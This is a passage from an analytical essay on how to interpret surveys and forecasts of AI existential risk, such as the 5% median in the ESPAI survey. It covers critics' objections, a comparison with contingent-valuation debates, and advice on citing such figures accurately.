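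These results support stated probabilities as a whole more than they support any distinction between 5% and 10%. Answers of 1%, 5% and 10% all fall in the lowest of the seven ranges, and ignoring differences within ranges of that width made ordinary forecasters' predictions only slightly less accurate on average. The superforecasters could evidently make finer distinctions, but they did so on questions that closed an average of 76 days after the forecast, which gave them frequent feedback that nobody gets on AI catastrophe.

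The early results from XPT are the closest thing to a test of AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the 38 questions with known outcomes, the median participant was 1.82 standard deviations more accurate than a sample of the educated public. That is the difference between the middle of a ranking and the bottom 3%. Participants' short-run forecasts therefore contained real information, although individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

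But forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. If either the worried forecasters or the sceptics had held their view because they understood the world better, that group should have made more accurate short-run forecasts.

The result doesn't show that the long-run forecasts are meaningless. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with how an AI catastrophe might happen, and someone could understand that subject well and still misjudge the price of hydrogen. On four measures of AI progress, including the mathematics olympiad, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. But the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both subjects,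 which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

The XPT participants who best predicted one another's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. But most participants gave fairly low estimates, so those who assumed that others agreed with them would predict better if their own estimates were low. The result is therefore not evidence that the lower probabilities are right.

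### Agreement among language models

Answers can be consistent and fit an explanation without coming from independent judgments. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models averaged between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question varied far more, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points compared with 4.6 for the models.

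Each model answered five times in separate sessions with no record of its earlier answers, so memory could not make it consistent. About 54% of the variance in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings. Kauk does not regard the models' outputs as beliefs, though the same result from people who could not remember their earlier answers would look like good evidence that many of them had stable views. The models' outputs can be stable because the same training produces similar text each time.

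The models also gave reasons for their answers, and in 88% of cases they named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Longer reasoning hardly changed their best estimates, but it widened their ranges, mostly upwards. A person who kept to her estimate after further thought and always gave the same reason for it would seem to have a settled opinion.

About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the 10% probably reflects what people have written, including published results from surveys like ESPAI, and later training that shapes how models answer. The prompt may also have contributed. Besides the ESPAI question, it listed four ways AI could cause a disaster, with examples, and the researchers who answered ESPAI weren't shown that list.

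Many answers can amount to very little evidence when they share a source. Suppose the error in each model's estimate has a correlation of 0.1 with the error in every other model's. The average of 241 estimates is then only as reliable as the average of about 10 independent ones (241/(1 + 240 × 0.1)). If the errors of the 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's general question were equally correlated, their average would also be only as reliable as that of about 10 independent answers, so recruiting thousands more would barely improve it as a guide to the true risk.

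The researchers' answers are too widely spread for most of them to have copied a single figure. They could still have picked up different figures from different colleagues, or adjusted their own towards one they had read. ESPAI's invitation linked to earlier editions of the survey, though Grace points out that the linked pages did not feature extinction prominently. Someone who borrowed a figure of 5% may sincerely believe it, but their answer adds no new evidence about the risk. AI Impacts could test whether its earlier results influence answers by omitting the links from a random half of its invitations.

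## What can be claimed when a survey median is cited?

Most people meet the results of these surveys as a single number in a news story. After the 2023 ESPAI results came out in January 2024, headlines repeated one message, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summarised as "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity". A reader could take that sentence to make any of three claims:

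- The answer claim: at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more when they answered a particular question.
- The belief claim: AI experts believe that the risk is about 5%.
- The risk claim: the risk is about 5%.

A claim about what respondents answered is true as long as the answers were counted correctly and the question is described correctly. It doesn't depend on how respondents arrived at their numbers, so people on both sides of the dispute can accept it.

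The claim that experts believe the risk is about 5% requires much more. Respondents must have reported beliefs they held, most of those beliefs must be near 5%, and the respondents must resemble the experts who didn't answer. The claim is false if most respondents invented a number, but it is also false if their disagreement is real. The middle half of the answers probably ran from 1% to 20%. If those answers reflect firm beliefs, experts disagree widely and 5% is only the median. Someone who thinks the disagreement is real can say that half of the respondents believe the risk is 5% or more, but not that experts believe it is about 5%.

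The risk claim is justified only if there is reason to think the median is accurate, and neither reading gives one. In the AI Impacts FAQ on ESPAI, Katja Grace concedes that experts' predictions on many questions vary so widely that each expert must be fairly inaccurate on average. She adds that this leaves open whether their combined judgment is good.

A combined estimate can be accurate even when nobody had a number in mind beforehand. In 1907 Francis Galton described a competition in which 787 people guessed how much an ox would weigh after butchering, and the median guess was within 1% of the truth. But those people had looked at the ox, and many knew cattle, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Experts who share sources may also share mistakes.

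### Does "at least 5%" hold across the versions?

In the October 2025 FAQ, Grace makes a more careful claim than the headlines did. She says that the median researcher, among the thousands who took part, gives extinction or a comparable outcome a probability of at least 5%. She again argues that a broad event can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes, so a median of 5% for the narrower event implies a median of at least 5% for the broad one.

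This reasoning also holds for medians, because if every researcher gives the broad event at least as high a probability as the narrow one, the median for the broad event must be at least as high too. But the laws of probability apply to beliefs, and people can type numbers that break those laws, as the higher median for loss of control suggests they did. If respondents had no beliefs, four similar medians would show only that similar questions produce similar numbers. Grace's argument can't refute the no-belief reading because it assumes that respondents have beliefs.

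The claim "at least 5%" needs no such argument if it is about the answers respondents gave, because at least half of them answered 5% or more in every version of the question.

Grace calls the finding robust across question variants. It does hold across those four, but all of them asked for percentages, so they don't test whether the answer format changes the result. This matters more for a claim of "at least 5%" than for "about 5%", because the best-known format effect lowered people's estimates.

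Her own figures allow a rough estimate of how large an effect would change the result. She calculates that the median for the extinction questions would still be 5% if the least concerned 5% of people had dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the question. So at least 55% of those who answered gave 5% or more. To lower the median, a new format would have to move at least five in every hundred respondents from 5% or more to below 5%, and possibly many more. Such a shift is easy to imagine if asking for odds has even a fraction of the effect on AI researchers that it had on the college graduates.

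Grace doubts that people who write 5% mean something far smaller, partly because so many others wrote 10% or 50%. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the enormous drop in estimates only once. Even if it turned out to be common, she argues, we would still have to ask whether the lower answers were more reliable than the usual ones, so it's too early to say that the drop undermines ESPAI. This is a fair defence against replacing 5% with one in a million. But if nobody knows which format comes closer to what people think, neither format supports a claim about what they believe.

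The answers are more useful as evidence that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, a use Grace also describes. This doesn't depend on any exact figure, since a researcher can take a danger seriously without having a probability for it. Thousands of answers above zero make it hard to maintain that nobody in the field worries, as people have often said or assumed. If nobody did, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured.

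### Who answered, and what did the questions assume?

The survey results describe the people who responded, but the headlines were about researchers in general. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear AI, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task.

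Dietterich is right about the question that had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. But the extinction questions reported in the headlines did not ask respondents to assume that such machines would exist, so someone who thinks they are impossible could have answered 0%.

His refusal raises a bigger problem, because when sceptics decline to take part, concerned people are overrepresented. Grace replies in the FAQ that only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that they could have seen at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. This limits the bias but doesn't remove it. If everyone who left would have answered 0%, the true median would be the answer about 41% of the way up the existing answers, ranked from lowest to highest. Grace reports that the answer 45% of the way up is still 5%, but gives no figure for 41%.

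A larger number of people never opened the survey. The 15% response rate is not unusual, since Grace cites an analysis that predicts about 10% for an invitation list of this size, but the sample could still be biased. The measured differences between people who responded and people who didn't were small or would have lowered the survey's estimates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction, so better coverage of this group would have raised the estimates.

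Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that junior researchers who get less email were more likely to respond. She also notes that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A survey of people who published at six technical venues doesn't measure what "AI experts" think if the term includes people who study AI's effects on society.

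Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey and complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. One version of the ESPAI question partly names a mechanism, loss of control, and respondents gave higher answers to it. Vagueness therefore didn't obviously inflate the 5%, although naming a mechanism can also make a disaster seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

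Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees. She thinks people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and that the right response is often urgent, more dedicated study of the problem. She and her critics are therefore close on the risk claim and mostly disagree about whether the question is worth asking. None of the critics estimates how far a better sample or better questions would move the median, so the word "exaggerates" in the article's title goes beyond what they establish.

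### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the risk claim altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by counting similar past events, the way car insurers do, because nothing similar enough has happened. Astronomers can calculate the probability of a large asteroid impact from a theory, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to big ones, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, which a government might trust if they had a good record.

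Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good record reveals almost nothing about a forecaster's skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They calculate that reliably showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

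Those figures are so large because the calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck largely determines who scores better. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than any tournament has had. The Good Judgment Project had 380 questions, and only 38 of the XPT's have known outcomes.

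Narayanan and Kapoor say the tournament's medians mostly reflect how much different groups of participants "fret about AI". This is close to the view that people have lasting attitudes but no probabilities. But they praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasons, because policymakers can then judge whether those reasons are good enough. They call surveys of researchers that present only the combined numbers "misinformative", and advise policymakers to ignore the results.

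Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests partly on the view that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that those who want to restrict AI must justify their probabilities, so they discuss why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. Someone who thinks companies must first show that their technology is safe would disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and no survey could settle that.

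Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader who commented on their essay accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but asked why, given that uncertainty, policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That too is a judgment about an unprecedented event, and it needs the same kind of support that they find lacking in the forecasts.

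Grace also replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is betting on how large the benefits and harms will be, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Her argument supports consulting researchers, but it doesn't show that a median is the most useful thing to take from them, and their reasons may be more useful.

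### What happened when economists surveyed the value of nature

Economists had already argued over whether a doubtful number is better than none. Many people would pay something to protect a coast they will never visit, but no market price shows how much. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a programme, such as one to prevent oil spills, and ask people what they would pay for it. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the state paid for such a survey. Carson (2012), one of the researchers, reports that the survey put the value of avoiding another such spill at about $3 billion, and that Exxon settled for roughly that amount. A rival estimate put direct economic losses at $4 million.

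The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then had to decide whether such surveys could help set damages. It put the question to a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel also included Howard Schuman, who had studied people's opinions on obscure laws.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, were particularly struck by an experiment in which people would pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. They mention a possible explanation. The researchers had told respondents that 2,000 birds were much less than 1% of the population and that 200,000 were about 2%, so both may have sounded trivial. But the panel still thought the result raised serious questions. It regarded internal consistency as a minimum requirement for a survey, since nobody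 could check the answers against a true value.

In ESPAI, adding a 100-year deadline hardly changed the answers, much as adding 198,000 birds hardly changed them in the bird study. The loss-of-control question raises a worse problem, because it covers only part of what the general question covers but received a higher probability.

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, wanted surveys to pass an even stricter test, in which the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. An equivalent test for ESPAI would ask another group for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in some way other than loss of control. That group's mean and the loss-of-control mean should add up to the mean for AI advances in general. But the loss-of-control mean is 3.2 percentage points higher than the general one, so the new group's mean would have to be −3.2%.

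To Diamond and Hausman's knowledge, no valuation survey had ever passed. They blamed "an absence of preferences" and not bad survey methods, so they thought improvement was unlikely. They preferred to leave such values out of the calculations, which is their answer to the question in their subtitle, *Is Some Number Better than No Number?*

Hanemann (1994) defended the method in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, published in the same issue. He described how researchers had made surveys more reliable, for example by asking people to vote for or against a tax rise for a particular purpose instead of naming an amount. He also answered claims that the results conflict with economic theory.

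The disagreement suggests a way to test surveys about AI. Better questions should make people's answers more consistent if the answers conflict because the questions are poor, but should make little difference if they conflict because people have no view.

The NOAA panel took a position between the two, concluding that good surveys could give courts a starting point for setting damages if they met demanding conditions. It wanted researchers to ask for a vote on a stated price, remind people of their limited budgets and other things they could pay for, let them decline to answer, and ask why they voted as they did. The panel would consider a survey unreliable if its answers didn't vary properly with the size of the damage.

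Arrow and colleagues also distinguished biased answers from uninformative ones. In one study, the survey method overstated demand for strawberries by as much as 50% at some prices. The panel thought it would go too far to conclude that the survey gave no information about that demand.

*From Exxon to BP* (2012) reviewed research published between the 1989 Exxon spill and the 2010 BP spill to help readers judge whether the method is valid. Hausman published a new critique the same year, and Whitehead (2013) replied that the debate was still open. *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* has since proposed fuller standards than the panel's, based on two decades of further research.

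Carson argues that using some number is better than using none, because officials will in effect treat a missing value as zero or unlimited. Governments face the same difficulty with AI, because even if they ignore every estimate, they still have to act as if the risk were large or small.

But the two cases differ in what a survey tries to measure. The value of a distant coast to the public consists of what people care about, so if they have no preference, there may be nothing to measure. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how AI systems behave and what people do with them. Even if researchers turned out to have no beliefs about it, a writer could look for other evidence about the danger instead of citing the survey's number or saying nothing.

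### How figures go wrong in citation

Even when a survey reports its results carefully, articles that cite it may leave some of them out. ESPAI gave equal prominence to its date for automating all tasks, 2047, and its date for automating all occupations, 2116. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the study and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but a reader of those six would not have learned that a similar question produced a date 69 years later.

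Adamczewski concludes that readers will remember a single result in any case, so a survey report should give a combined one. His version puts the 50% date at 2073, and he recommends that even a short summary include a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A combined date prevents people from choosing whichever original date they like, but it is a forecast that no group of respondents gave. He admits that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, since no expert answered a question about 2048 or 2103. The combined date is useful as long as it is cited with the two original dates.

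The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake that was harder to repair when it reported predicted vote shares from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as probabilities. A footnote described the question differently again, as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario for AI progress. The Institute could correct the text but not the answers, and at least one participant admitted misreading the question. If both the Institute and its respondents can confuse a vote share with a probability, a journalist who has read only the summary is unlikely to notice the error.

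Readers can also misjudge a number that a report states correctly. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% probability of doom as a sign of optimism about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower. They suspected that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

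The headlines about ESPAI dropped the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they reported a question about two kinds of outcome as if it covered only one.

### Building a judgment with care

If people have to construct an answer, a survey can help them do it well. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed this in 1993 for surveys that value the environment. They wanted researchers to work like architects, who help to build something that will stand up, rather than archaeologists, who uncover something already there. In 1999 John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade called for a "building code" for such surveys. Their paper described the problems that arise at each of eight stages of forming a preference, and suggested remedies.

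Payne described one of these problems at a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop, recorded in the agency's *Stated Preference* (2000). He and his colleagues had asked people what they would pay for each of five environmental goods, varying the order of the goods. People valued a good much more highly when it came first than when it came later. People who began with oil spills, the most highly valued good, also offered more for clean air, birds and salmon than people who began with the red wolf, the least valued.

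The order therefore affected the total people would pay. But oil spills ranked above the other goods on every measure of value the team used, and simple attitude ratings showed the differences between goods more clearly than dollar amounts did. Payne concluded that people had some stable values, which dollar amounts expressed poorly.

A survey of AI researchers could apply the same approach to probabilities:

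1. Define the event exactly, with a deadline, and ask about extinction and disempowerment separately.
2. Present the best arguments on each side, written by people who accept them.
3. Ask for the estimate as a percentage and as odds, and show respondents when the two disagree.
4. Ask about narrower events, such as loss of control, and let people revise answers that contradict each other.
5. Accept a range, or no estimate at all, and record the reasons.
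6. Ask again some weeks later, without showing the earlier answer.

The result would support a claim about what researchers concluded after a specified amount of work, which is often more useful to a policymaker than a first reaction. It would not show what they believed beforehand, because the procedure is meant to change what they think.

Careful construction also gives the designers more influence. Julie Hewitt, an economist at the agency, observed at the workshop that officials could learn from Payne's results how to get a lower value, by asking about other goods first, and by implication how to get a higher one. Designers of probability surveys have similar choices. Suppose a survey divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen. Someone who gives each step 60%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends with about 5%, while someone who gives each step 80%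 ends with about 26%. A survey that instead listed six separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe might lead the same people to much higher totals. As a safeguard, worried and sceptical researchers could each design a procedure, with respondents assigned to one or the other at random. If the two medians were close, the designers' choices would have mattered little.

Experience might also make estimates more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position that most researchers accept, in which consumers construct preferences when a product is new to them and develop more stable ones later. Practice might have the same effect on AI researchers' estimates, but without feedback they could just as easily settle at the wrong level.

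### How to cite the 5%

Most writers who cite a survey median have to rely on existing surveys. To judge the median, readers need any information that would change its meaning. For ESPAI's general extinction question, that information fits in a short table.

| What to give | ESPAI's general extinction question |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | Probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline |
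| Answer format | A percentage, which respondents typed in |
| Population | 1,321 authors from six AI research venues; 15% of those contacted took part in the survey |
| Date | October 2023 |
| Spread | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, interquartile range 19 percentage points |
| Other versions | Median 10% for loss of control and 5% for a catastrophe within 100 years; no version in odds |

A headline has no room for all of this, but it can still report what respondents answered and name both outcomes in the question. "Researchers think there's a 5 percent chance" should become "Half of AI researchers in survey put chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more."

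The first paragraph of the article can then give most of the remaining details: "In October 2023, 1,321 researchers typed in a percentage for the chance that advances in AI will ever cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Half answered 5% or more, and at least a quarter answered 19% or more. In a separate group, asked about humans losing control of AI, the median answer was 10%. The survey did not test whether researchers would give lower figures if they answered in odds."
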